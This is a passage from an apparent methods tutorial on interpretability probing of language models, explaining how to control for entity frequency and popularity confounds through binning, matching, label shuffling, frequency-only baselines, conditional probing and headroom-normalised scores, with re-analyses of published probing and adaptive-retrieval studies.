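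The right way to average the bin scores depends on what the average is for. Weighting the bins equally gives never-mentioned entities a sixth of the total weight, although they make up about 1% of the test set. If a probe is meant to detect hallucinations, the weights should match how often users ask about entities in each bin. For a claim about what a model represents, the scores for individual bins are more informative than any average.

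### Interpreting the pattern

If a probe performs at chance in every bin, popularity or something closely tied to it probably produced the overall score. The activations may still encode the property. The probe may have learned popularity because it was the easier signal in the training data, in which case a probe trained on different examples might succeed. The bins may also be too small to show a modest effect.

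A probe that scores above chance in every bin is using some information beyond the entity's popularity bin. That information could be the property itself or another confound, such as the type of entity, the length of its name or, for truth probes, how often the two names in a statement appear together.

Sometimes a probe works only in the popular bins. The model may encode the property only for popular entities, which would fit Merullo and colleagues' finding that relations become more linear as their terms co-occur more often. But the probe may also have had too few rare entities to learn from, or the labels for rare entities may be less reliable. Training a second probe on rare entities alone would help separate these explanations. If the second probe works, the model encodes the property for rare entities, and the first probe had learned weights that don't suit them.

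A probe that does best in the lowest and highest bins, and worst in the middle, may still be using frequency. When bins hold equal numbers of examples, those at the ends usually cover a wider range of frequencies than those in the middle, so the probe has more variation to detect.

### How many bins

Statisticians conventionally use five bins when they apply the same method to compare treated and untreated patients who differ in age or health. The usual reference is William Cochran's 1968 paper, *The Effectiveness of Adjustment by Subclassification in Removing Bias in Observational Studies*. He found that dividing people into five groups by one variable removes about 90% of the bias that the variable causes. For a probe, the bias is the part of the gap in average score between positives and negatives that comes from their difference in frequency.

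The 90% figure assumes that the outcome changes roughly linearly with the variable, and in the same way in both groups. *The performance of different propensity score methods for estimating marginal hazard ratios* likewise limits the figure to linear effects. Both groups must also be present across the range of the variable, and the researcher must measure it accurately. The figure applies only to bias from the variable used to form the bins, so bias from an unmeasured confound can remain in full.

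The 90% figure can also be misleading for probes, because it applies to average scores, while AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered. Suppose the share of positives in the worked example rises smoothly with popularity, from 0% for the least popular entity to 100% for the most popular. The five bins would still have 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% positives, but a probe that detected exact frequency could now rank entities within each bin too. Its AUROC would be 0.69 in the two outer bins, 0.58 in the next two and 0.57 in the middle one.

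The next table gives the average of these within-bin AUROCs for different numbers of bins. It also gives the share of bias that binning removes when log frequency is normally distributed and differs only slightly between the classes.

| Equal-sized bins | Bias in average score removed | AUROC that exact frequency still reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.62 |
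| 10 | 96% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.54 |

With five bins, an average within-bin AUROC of 0.60 would therefore be weak evidence for anything beyond frequency, while 0.85 would be strong. Real probes should fall short of the values in the last column, because they detect frequency imperfectly and entities in the same bin differ little in frequency. The simplest safeguard is to rank the entities within each bin by log count and report the resulting AUROC next to the probe's.

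Simulations also suggest that five bins are often too few. Akers (2010), in *Determination of the optimal number of strata for bias reduction*, tried 3 to 20 groups with samples of 100 to 50,000 and found that more than five groups removed more bias, especially in large samples. He suspects that researchers use five mainly because it is convenient and keeps their results comparable with earlier work. A larger sample shrinks random error but not the bias left inside wide groups, so in a large enough dataset that bias can look like a statistically significant effect.

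A study of nutritional labels shows the variation that can remain within bins. *Estimating the average treatment effects of nutritional label use* (2014) grouped people by a score that predicted how much they used the labels, to compare similar people. With five groups, frequent label users still had higher scores than infrequent users in the same group. Using ten groups largely removed this difference. The study limited the number of groups by requiring a minimum number of people at each level of label use in every group.

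Ten bins are a reasonable default for probes if each bin has a few dozen examples of the rarer class; otherwise five are. Studies of whether models know an entity have used from three groups, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, to ten, in the study of Polish models. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* recommends repeating the analysis with different numbers of groups and using regression within each group to adjust for any remaining imbalance. If a probe's score keeps falling as the bins get narrower, frequency is probably still inflating it.

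Using more bins doesn't make up for a poor popularity measure. For example, dividing the rarest entities in Mozafari and colleagues' sample into finer bins by page views would sort them mostly at random, so every bin would still contain entities whose real frequencies differ.

### Bins with only one class

If every entity in a bin has the same label, there are no positive-negative pairs to compare and the AUROC is undefined. The researcher can merge the bin with its neighbour, which lets frequency vary more within the bin, or leave it out, which limits the conclusion to the remaining entities. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* mentions a study of schools that dropped the lowest of seven groups because it contained no suitable matches. Either way, the researcher should report how many entities the choice affected.

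In some datasets, such as those that contrast well-known people with invented names, the two groups don't overlap in popularity. No choice of bins can then separate the effect of being real from the effect of being mentioned. Separating them requires different examples, such as real people whom the training text hardly mentions.

### Matching and resampling

A researcher can change the dataset so that both classes have the same distribution of popularity, instead of scoring the probe separately in each bin. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, describes the general idea as an attempt to replicate a randomised experiment with non-randomised data.

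The simplest version keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives in every bin. In the worked example, this means keeping 20 of each in each of the two outer bins, 60 of each in each of the next two, and all 200 entities in the middle bin. That leaves 520 of the 1,000 entities. Ranking these 520 by bin gives an AUROC of 0.5.

A more precise version pairs each positive with the negative whose log count is closest, and discards the positive if the two log counts differ by more than a set limit. With a limit of 0.1 in base-10 logarithms, the more popular member of a pair has at most 26% more mentions than the other. Akers explains that lowering the limit reduces bias but discards more data. To keep more of the data, a researcher can match each positive with several negatives, but the number should be the same for every positive. Otherwise, the share of positives could vary with popularity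 again.

Weighting keeps all the data. In the lowest bin of the example, each positive would get a weight of 5 and each negative a weight of 0.56, so that the weights in each class add up to 100. However, the result depends heavily on those 20 positives.

If an existing probe's AUROC drops to 0.5 on a matched test set, the activations may still encode the property. To find out, the researcher has to train a new probe on a matched training set.

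The best evidence comes from matching both the training set and the test set for popularity. If only the training set is matched, the direction the probe learns for "politician" may still partly overlap with a direction for frequency, and this overlap would raise the probe's accuracy on a test set where most politicians are famous.

A matched training set is also smaller, and a probe with thousands of weights may do worse just because it has fewer examples. A fair comparison is with a probe trained on the same number of entities, chosen at random from the original set.

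### Shuffling labels within bins

Shuffling the labels separately within each bin can reveal a frequency confound, which Hewitt and Liang's random labels can't do. In the worked example, the lowest bin would still have 20 positives and the highest 180, but the positive entities in each bin would be random. A new probe trained and tested on these labels can still reach an AUROC of about 0.82 if the activations reveal an entity's bin, even though it can't succeed by detecting the property. The real probe has to beat the new probe's score, which may be far above 0.5.

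He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used this method to study when a language model learns categories of words. At 32 points during training, they probed the output-table vectors that Pythia-160M uses to score possible next tokens. For each of 35 categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, they trained a linear probe to separate tokens in the category from all others. The median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

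They then sorted tokens into bins by frequency, number of characters, vector length, and features such as whether the token begins with a space. In one control, they shuffled the category labels within these bins, and in the other, they replaced each category with random tokens from the same bins. The two controls are very similar, since both produce a random set of tokens that resembles the real category in everything except meaning. They repeated each control 20 times per category and took the 95th percentile of the results as the score to beat.

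After 512 of the 143,000 training steps, 33 of the 35 categories beat both controls, and all 35 did by step 1,000. The median accuracy was 0.170 above the median threshold at step 512 and 0.272 above it at the end of training.

A margin of 0.272 is large enough that imperfect matching is unlikely to explain the typical result. The matching was inexact because He and colleagues counted frequency in a separate evaluation text instead of the model's training data, and relaxed the criteria when a bin had no suitable tokens. Twenty repetitions are too few for a strong claim about a single category. Even if the real probe beats all 20, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. With 999 repetitions, it could reach 0.001.

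They also found a problem that these controls don't detect. Their random split could put "dog" in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, and 37% of the positive test tokens had such a variant in the training set. When they kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.841. One category, nouns for relations, dropped to 0.500 at every point in training, so its earlier success had come entirely from recognising variants. Entities with several names pose the same risk. A probe trained on "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart" may recognise "Mozart" in the test set, even if the two sets are well matched for popularity.

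## What a classifier given only frequency would score

A frequency-only baseline is a classifier or regression that predicts the label from frequency, or a proxy for it, without using activations. Ranking entities by popularity alone is a simple baseline of this kind, and it gave an AUROC of 0.82 in the five-bin example.

### The simplest case

Suppose log frequency follows a normal distribution in both classes, with the same standard deviation, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart. Pick one positive and one negative at random. The difference between their log frequencies, measured in standard deviations, also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The positive ranks higher whenever this difference is above zero, so

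AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, so Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

If the classes are equally common, the most accurate rule puts its cut-off halfway between the two averages. Each average is then d/2 standard deviations from the cut-off, which gives

best accuracy = Φ(d/2).

| d | AUROC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
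| 1 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 93% |

If the standard deviation within each class is a factor of ten, d = 1 means the typical positive has ten times as many mentions as the typical negative, and d = 2 means a hundred times. Gaps like these are easy to create by accident because entity frequencies vary so much.

A probe's score means little until we know d. If d were 0.2, frequency alone would score an AUROC of 0.56, so a probe's 0.90 would be strong evidence of something beyond frequency. If d were 2, frequency alone would score higher than the probe. Researchers can calculate d from just the labels and the log counts, before running the model.

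The formulas fail when the two classes differ in how widely their log frequencies are spread. Suppose both classes have the same average log frequency, but the positives have twice the spread, so they include most of the very famous and very obscure entities. Ranking entities by frequency gives an AUROC of 0.50, while ranking them by distance from the average, in either direction, gives 0.70. A baseline that assumes a positive label becomes steadily more likely, or steadily less likely, as mentions increase would miss this signal.

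A linear probe might pick out both very rare and very common names, because each group could shift the activations in its own direction and a weighted sum of the activations could detect both shifts. This is the main reason for giving the frequency-only baseline a flexible form.

### Building a fair baseline

A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is. The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts how sensitive a language model is to shortcuts in physics problems, with an AUROC of 0.76. That is 0.28 better than asking a language model to judge and 0.16 better than a classifier that uses the model's written reasoning, but only 0.03 better than a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The 95% interval for that last difference runs from −0.07 to 0.14, so the probe may have no advantage over the entropy classifier.

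The baseline should use the same entities, the same split into training and test sets, and the same number of training labels as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a text classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a gap of about 0.07 between a probe and a baseline could come from the amount of training data alone. The number of labels matters less for a baseline whose only input is frequency, since it has very little to learn.

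The probe and the baseline also have to be scored with the same metric. At d = 1, frequency gives an accuracy of 69% and an AUROC of 0.76. A paper that compared a probe's AUROC with the baseline's accuracy could report a gain of seven points for a probe that did no better than frequency.

The input should be log frequency, for the reasons given earlier. A noisy proxy weakens the baseline. Suppose d is 2 for true log frequency, but log page views add random noise with the same variance as true log frequency has within each class. For log page views, d falls to 1.41 and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.84. A probe that scored 0.90 by detecting true frequency would then beat the baseline and appear to detect something other than frequency.

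There are several reasonable choices for the form of the baseline:

- A threshold predicts one label below a cut-off and the other above it.
- Logistic regression gives a smooth S-shaped curve that only rises or only falls.
- A spline joins several short curves, so it can change direction.
- Boosted trees add up many small decision trees and can fit almost any shape.

Logistic regression with frequency as its only input can't achieve a higher AUROC than ranking entities by frequency, because its predicted probability only rises with frequency and so leaves the order unchanged. The two scores can therefore match even when the true relationship changes direction. Detecting such a change requires a more flexible model, such as a spline or decision trees.

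In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) had RedPajama's 3- and 7-billion-parameter models answer questions, and counted how often short token sequences from the questions and answers occurred in 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' training text. The frequency of the question's wording predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6 on open-domain questions. Answers with more frequent wording were usually more likely to be correct, up to a point, but the most frequent answers were often wrong, partly because the model sometimes produced just "Q:", the start of another question, instead of an answer.

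Their results also show that a flexible baseline can overfit. They trained decision trees on these counts and the model's probabilities. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, trees up to 20 levels deep were 99.8% accurate on the training examples but 73.4% accurate on the test examples. Trees with three levels scored 79.6% and 78.1%. Overfitting weakens the baseline, so researchers should choose its complexity by cross-validation within the training set, as they would for the probe.

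### KEEN and its footnote

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) contains the clearest published comparison of a probe with popularity. Its probe, KEEN, estimates how much a model knows about an entity from the entity's name alone. Gottesman and Geva gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by the name, and took the activations at the name's last token from three consecutive layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled each activation value to between 0 and 1 and averaged over the three layers to get a vector z. The prediction is σ(θ · z), where θ is a set of learned weights and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1.

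They tested the probe on two tasks. In the first, the target was the share of questions about an entity that the model answered correctly. They used 3,472 entities from PopQA, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and held out 694 entities for testing. In the second, the model wrote biographies, and the target was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported.

Gottesman and Geva analysed seven models but left Vicuna 7B out of the results because it answered questions poorly and behaved inconsistently. The table shows how strongly question-answering accuracy correlated with total Wikipedia page views and with the probe's predictions:

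| Model | Page views | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.60 |

On biographies, the probe's correlation was 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B, while the correlation for page views was only 0.37 for Vicuna. Gottesman and Geva conclude that popularity is useful for general trends but often fails to predict what a model knows about a particular entity.

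A footnote makes this conclusion much less secure. It reports that replacing raw page views with a thresholded version of log popularity raised the correlation for Vicuna's biographies from 0.37 to 0.65, almost equal to the probe's 0.66. The same popularity data then explained 42% of the variance instead of 14%. The probe stayed ahead for every other model and task, but the footnote doesn't give the margins.

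Such a large change is not surprising. The reported figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits, and a few hugely popular entities dominate any straight line through raw page views. Suppose log views follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, in natural logarithms, and accuracy rises in a straight line with log views. The correlation with raw views is then the correlation with log views multiplied by

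s / √(exp(s²) − 1).

For s = 1.5, this factor is about 0.51, so a correlation of 0.60 with log views would be 0.31 with raw views, close to the table's figure for page views. The low figures for raw views are therefore poor evidence that popularity is uninformative, though this doesn't prove that log views would have matched the probe on questions.

The comparison was also uneven because Gottesman and Geva fitted the probe's thousands of weights to the labels but used raw page views without any fitting. They also kept the version of the probe with the highest correlation on a validation set. A fairer test would have fitted a spline from log views to the same training labels.

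The near-tie on biographies is also weak evidence. Judging by the p-values Gottesman and Geva report, the test set had only about 40 people, so the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.44 to 0.81. A fitted baseline on the question-answering task would be much more informative because that task has far more test entities.

That baseline should probably include entity type as well, because films and footballers get different questions, and some kinds of question are easier than others. In a version of the probe that Gottesman and Geva designed to be easier to interpret, tokens such as "Movie", "Players" and "Senator" raised the predicted score. They take these tokens to mark areas that the model knows well, but the tokens could also mark entities that get easy questions.

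Frequency could also explain two further results that seem to support KEEN. Probes trained on question-answering accuracy predicted the accuracy of biographies, with correlations of about 0.6. A probe that detected fame would probably also transfer, because models do better on famous people in both tasks. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia passages, separately for each of 20 entities. The model's accuracy on the entity rose by 0.16 on average and the probe's score by 0.18, while scores for other entities hardly changed. But fine-tuning exposed the model to the entity's name many more times, so a probe that detected familiarity with the name could show the same pattern.

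### Using popularity to decide when to look something up

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used popularity as a classifier in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the paper that introduced PopQA. They used it to decide when a model should get help from a retrieved passage. If a question's subject had fewer page views than a threshold, their system searched Wikipedia and added a passage to the question. Otherwise the model answered without one. For each type of question, such as who directed a film, they chose the threshold that gave the most correct answers on a development set.

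The rule can help because retrieval sometimes makes a correct answer wrong. For GPT-3 davinci-003, the largest model they tested, a retrieved passage corrected a wrong answer on 17% of questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%. Their best system used popularity to choose between retrieved passages and passages that GPT-3 wrote. It answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. With a standard keyword search, GPT-3 needed retrieval for only 40% of questions, while small models needed it for almost all of them.

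Each model needs its own baseline, even when the questions are the same. The logarithm of popularity correlated with correctness at roughly 0.4 for davinci-003, but only about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

Later replications suggest that the separate thresholds matter. *When to Retrieve* (2024) used a single threshold of 707,000 page views for Llama-2 7B and retrieved for 99.86% of questions. *Embedding-Informed Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) set a threshold for each question type on a model of the same size and family, and retrieved for 69.8%. The two studies used different search systems, which may explain some of the difference. But a single threshold applies the same popularity cutoff to every type of question, even though a model may know the country of an obscure town and not the director of a fairly popular film.

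Huang and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide whether to retrieve, using the model's early activations. With this network, the model answered 33.1% of questions correctly while retrieving for 57.9%, compared with 32.0% correct under the popularity rule, a difference of about 40 questions out of 3,600. They argue that the method works because early activations reflect entity frequency, and their plots show questions about frequent and rare entities in different regions. Activations from later layers gave almost the same accuracy as those from the first layer, where the model has had little chance to recall facts about the entity. This fits their explanation, although the first layer also contains information about the type of question.

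Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, used popularity more flexibly. They tuned seven kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and boosted trees, and combined the best two. One version used the lowest, highest and average page views of the entities in a question, and another used how often the entities occurred in a large text collection. They report that at least one of their external features matched methods based on the language model's uncertainty on each of six datasets.

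However, neither popularity nor frequency beat the better of two trivial policies, always retrieving and never retrieving, by more than 0.2 percentage points (one question in 500) on any of the six datasets. On several datasets, the classifiers retrieved for over 90% of questions. Because a classifier that gives every question the same label can still score well on accuracy after retrieval, that accuracy is a poor measure of whether a classifier can tell known entities from unknown ones.

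*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced page views with mention counts from OLMo-2's training text. The system retrieves when the entities in a question average fewer than 1,000 mentions. It then checks each sentence the model writes, and retrieves again if the sentence links two entities that never occur near each other in the training text. It beat the best alternative by 5 to 12 percentage points on two sets of multi-step questions.

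This gain comes from both stages together, and frequency may have contributed little. Min and colleagues report that results are stable for thresholds from 1,000 to 10 million mentions. If frequency accounted for most of the gain, changing the threshold by a factor of 10,000 should have made a clear difference. The co-occurrence check probably contributed more.

Other work has replaced popularity with the model's own uncertainty. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 ways of estimating uncertainty with eight recent retrieval methods, and found that the established uncertainty estimates did about as well with less computation. The section on knowledge probes covers a Polish study that tests a popularity-only gate.

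### Other simple inputs

A probe could detect properties other than frequency from a name, so researchers should also report baselines that use the name's length in characters, its number of tokens, and its character n-grams (short runs of letters such as "ski" or "FC").

The number of tokens in a name is partly another measure of frequency, because tokenizers tend to keep common strings whole and split rare ones, but it has the advantage of being specific to the model. Character n-grams capture spelling cues that can reveal a person's nationality or show that a name is invented. If a classifier using only these n-grams scores as well as the probe, the model may not need to have stored anything about the individual entity.

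Studies of other kinds of text already use baselines like these. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) compares probes for language proficiency with boosted trees given only essay length and average sentence and word length. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for authorship with character n-grams, word n-grams, 14 surface statistics and the model's input embeddings (the token vectors before the network processes them). All of these baselines go through the same cross-validation as the probe.

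The choice of layer can give the probe an unfair advantage. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sensibly subtracts the strongest baseline from the probe's accuracy, but it uses the probe's peak accuracy across layers. If researchers pick the best of dozens of layers by test score, that score may be high partly by chance, while the baseline is scored only once. They can avoid this by choosing the layer on validation data or fixing it in advance, as *Represented but misread* does when it compares models at two-thirds of their depth.

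### What a tie means

If a frequency-only baseline matches a probe's accuracy, frequency could be enough to explain the probe's score, but the match doesn't show that the probe uses frequency. Suppose a "politician" probe and a frequency baseline are each 80% accurate on the same 100 people. If the probe detects only frequency, and does so perfectly, both will get the same 20 people wrong. If it detects occupation and its errors are unrelated to fame, they will share only about four errors. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it is 80% in both. Testing the probe on obscure politicians and famous athletes would help, as would checking whether adding the activations to the frequency baseline improves its score.

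*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) is a good example of how to word such a result. Its probes detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For a Gemma model, a classifier that used only weighted word counts had an AUROC within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's. The paper concludes only that the probe may partly rely on surface features.

The paper's conclusion about a Llama model is too strong. It takes a gap of 0.03 to 0.08 between the probe and the text classifier as evidence that the activations contain structure that the text alone can't provide. But the model computes its activations from the text, so a better text classifier might close the gap. Similarly, a probe that beats a frequency baseline may still get much of its score from frequency, because the baseline uses only one measure of frequency in one form.

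A probe score below the frequency-only baseline is not evidence that the model represents the property, even if the score is far above chance. The activations may still encode the property.

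## Testing what activations add beyond frequency

Subtracting a frequency-only baseline's score from a probe's score can hide information that the activations add, because the probe and the baseline may get different examples right. Suppose frequency and occupation each separate politicians from athletes by one standard deviation, and the two signals are independent. If the activations contain occupation information but no frequency information, the probe and the baseline both have an AUROC of 0.76, so the difference is zero. However, a classifier that uses both signals has an AUROC of 0.84. If the activations contain only frequency information, the difference is also zero, but combining the probe and the baseline still gives 0.76.

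The more informative comparison is therefore between frequency alone and frequency plus activations.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues developed this kind of comparison for linguistic properties in *Conditional probing* (2021). Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a fixed vector for each word predicts it well. Activations that encoded only the exceptions, such as "run" used as a noun, would score worse than the fixed vectors, even though they would contain the information the fixed vectors lack.

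Their method has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the activations so that both probes have inputs of the same size.
2. Train a second probe on the baseline and the activations together.
3. Score both on the same held-out examples and subtract the first score from the second.

The second probe always includes the baseline, so the activations don't score lower for lacking information the baseline contains, or higher for repeating it.

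If the score is the log loss, the difference estimates a quantity called conditional V-information. Let Y be the label, B the baseline and A the activations. V is the set of classifiers that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones, and each classifier f in V turns an input into a probability for every possible label. The uncertainty that remains about Y once we know B is

H_V(Y | B) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[B](Y)].

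Here f[B](Y) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, and E is the average over examples. With both inputs available, the remaining uncertainty is H_V(Y | B, A). The conditional V-information is the reduction:

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A).

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is bits. When half the people on a list are politicians, guessing leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If frequency reduces this to 0.8 bits, and frequency plus activations reduce it to 0.5, the activations add 0.3 bits.

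A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the label that the text lacks. They can, however, make that information easier to use. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but only for someone who can do unlimited work to decode it. Restricting the classifiers to V lets a researcher measure how much easier the model's processing makes it to predict the label.

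They tested the method on ELMo and on RoBERTa, with each model's own fixed word vectors as the baseline. The table gives bits of V-information for ELMo's two contextual layers:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (finer tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
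| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Subtracting separate scores makes layer 2 look clearly worse than layer 1 at part of speech. Conditional probing shows that most of this gap arises because layer 2 lost information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, too, the information that the word vectors lacked stayed accessible into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. Conditioning on the word vectors did not change the pattern across layers for recognising names or sentiment.

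The same thing could happen with frequency. If a "politician" probe scores worse in late layers, the model may have discarded information about fame while keeping information about occupation.

### Log frequency as the baseline

To apply the method to entities, the researcher uses log frequency as the baseline. Adding a few spline terms also helps, because they let the baseline fit a nonlinear relationship with frequency. Without them, activations that encode only frequency could improve predictions by capturing that nonlinearity, and the improvement would look like new information.

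A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, applies to frequency along with everything else in the combined probe, so this probe may use frequency less well than the baseline does. Leaving the frequency terms unpenalised in both probes avoids this. Even then, thousands of activation values can make the combined probe overfit and score worse than frequency alone. A negative gain on held-out entities means that the probe failed to learn anything useful from the activations.

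The confidence interval should be for the gain itself, which means recalculating both scores on each bootstrap sample. A Polish study, described in the next section, uses a likelihood-ratio test for the same comparison.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they "decode" what a person is seeing or doing from a brain scan, which is like probing brain activity instead of model activations. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, argue against controlling for a confound by adding it to the classifier's inputs, because the confound can raise the score and the score alone doesn't show which input it came from. This is a good reason not to report the combined score alone, but conditional probing avoids the problem by subtracting the score the confound achieves by itself. They also warn against using the classifier's weights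 to work out where the score came from, since a feature can have a large weight without correlating with the target. A small weight on log frequency would therefore not show that a combined probe makes no use of frequency.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A gain of 0.1 in R² is small if the baseline left 0.8 unexplained and large if it left 0.15. Garg allows for this by measuring a probe's score against a ceiling as well as the floor that simple inputs can reach. The ceiling is the best R² that the model's full input can support. The normalised score is

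U = (R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The denominator is called the headroom. With a ceiling of 0.9, a probe's R² of 0.6 gives a U of 0.63 if the floor is 0.1, but only 0.14 if the floor is 0.55.

Headroom can vanish for two reasons. One is that the target hardly depends on anything beyond the simple inputs, so the floor is already close to the ceiling. This would happen to a frequency floor on a list of celebrities and invented names, because mention counts separate the two groups almost perfectly. The other is that even the full input reveals little about the target, so the ceiling is low. An example is trying to predict birth years from common names that many people share. In both cases a probe has almost no room to score above the floor, and small errors in the scores cause large swings in U.

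Garg demonstrates the second case with small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies well, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ. When Garg moved to noisier data, U rose from 0.78 to 0.82, even though the R² of a probe for the studies' total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling fell too, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. Judged by R² or conditional probing alone, the representation would seem to have gotten worse, since the gain from adding activations also roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31. A researcher who compares gains between popularity bins could make the same mistake, because the bins may differ in how much there is to gain.

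U also has the weakness of simple subtraction, because it scores the probe and the floor separately. Garg therefore defines a second version that replaces the probe's R² with the R² from the simple inputs and activations combined. For numerical targets, the numerator of this second version is the gain from conditional probing, measured in R².

#### Four published probing studies

Garg calculated floors for four well-known sets of probes, using only the text or moves that the models received. The ceiling for the three language datasets is unknown because predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data can't provide. Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. The floors may also be too low, which would raise U, so the values of U are approximate.

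For Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates, the floor came from character n-grams of the name, two to four characters long. The probe columns give R² for Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Spelling floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
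| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name predicts a surprising amount about where it is, but the probes for world and US places recovered most of what spelling missed. The New York result is much weaker because the floor's 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, so even the larger model's probe did no better than a classifier that could learn from borough names and street numbers. The floor for entertainment may be low partly because its split was stricter, with all of a creator's works kept on the same side.

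The second study concerns Othello, a board game in which a move flips any opposing discs it traps. Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves and used probes to read the state of each square from its activations. Garg's strictest floor was given which player had placed each disc but did not simulate flips. It labelled squares black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a linear probe. Adding the activations to this floor's inputs changed accuracy by −0.001, so the linear probe revealed no information beyond disc placement. A nonlinear probe reached 89% and recovered 45% of the headroom.

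A linear probe did much better when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. It was 99% accurate against a floor of 81%, and recovered 92% of the headroom. The choice of floor also mattered, because against the weakest one, which used only the square's position and the move number, the linear black-or-white probe would have recovered 33% of the headroom and looked like a modest success.

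To check Marks and Tegmark's truth probes, Garg trained classifiers on the wording of the statements. Their accuracy was close to chance within most datasets, but it reached 99% on "larger than" statements and 97% on "smaller than" ones, because the number words reveal the answer. Transfer to other datasets is therefore much better evidence of a representation of truth than high probe accuracy within those two datasets, which is poor evidence. A wording classifier trained on both number datasets got 49% of the Spanish translations right, compared with 97% for the probes. One trained on statements about cities and their negations got 50% of negated translations right, compared with 96% and 99% for the probes on two sizes of model.

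U also makes no sense in one transfer case. Wording cues learned from "larger than" statements reverse for "smaller than" ones, so the floor's accuracy was 0%. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 7%, which is above the floor but useless for detecting truth.

The last study, by Chen and colleagues, used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The most accurate probes scored between 94% and 98%, and the floors, classifiers that used only the wording of the conversations, scored between 92% and 98%. All four probe scores fell within the floors' 95% intervals. Probe and floor never differed by more than about two percentage points, but the floors left so little headroom that U still ranged from −0.24 to 0.27. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with known attributes, so the text was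 full of clues to those attributes. These accuracies therefore can't establish that the chat model represents its user, though it may still do so.

None of the four re-analyses used frequency as a floor. Spelling may capture a little of it, since some letter sequences are typical of common names, but a spelling classifier can't learn that a particular name occurs millions of times. The table of places and dates therefore doesn't show whether frequency contributed to those probes' results. Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich floors when no single choice is obvious. For places, a researcher could start with spelling, then add log frequency, then static embeddings (discussed in the section on place and time).

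### Why adjusting for page views is not adjusting for frequency

All these methods assume that the baseline includes the confound. When the training corpus is private, the baseline usually includes only page views, so some confounding remains.

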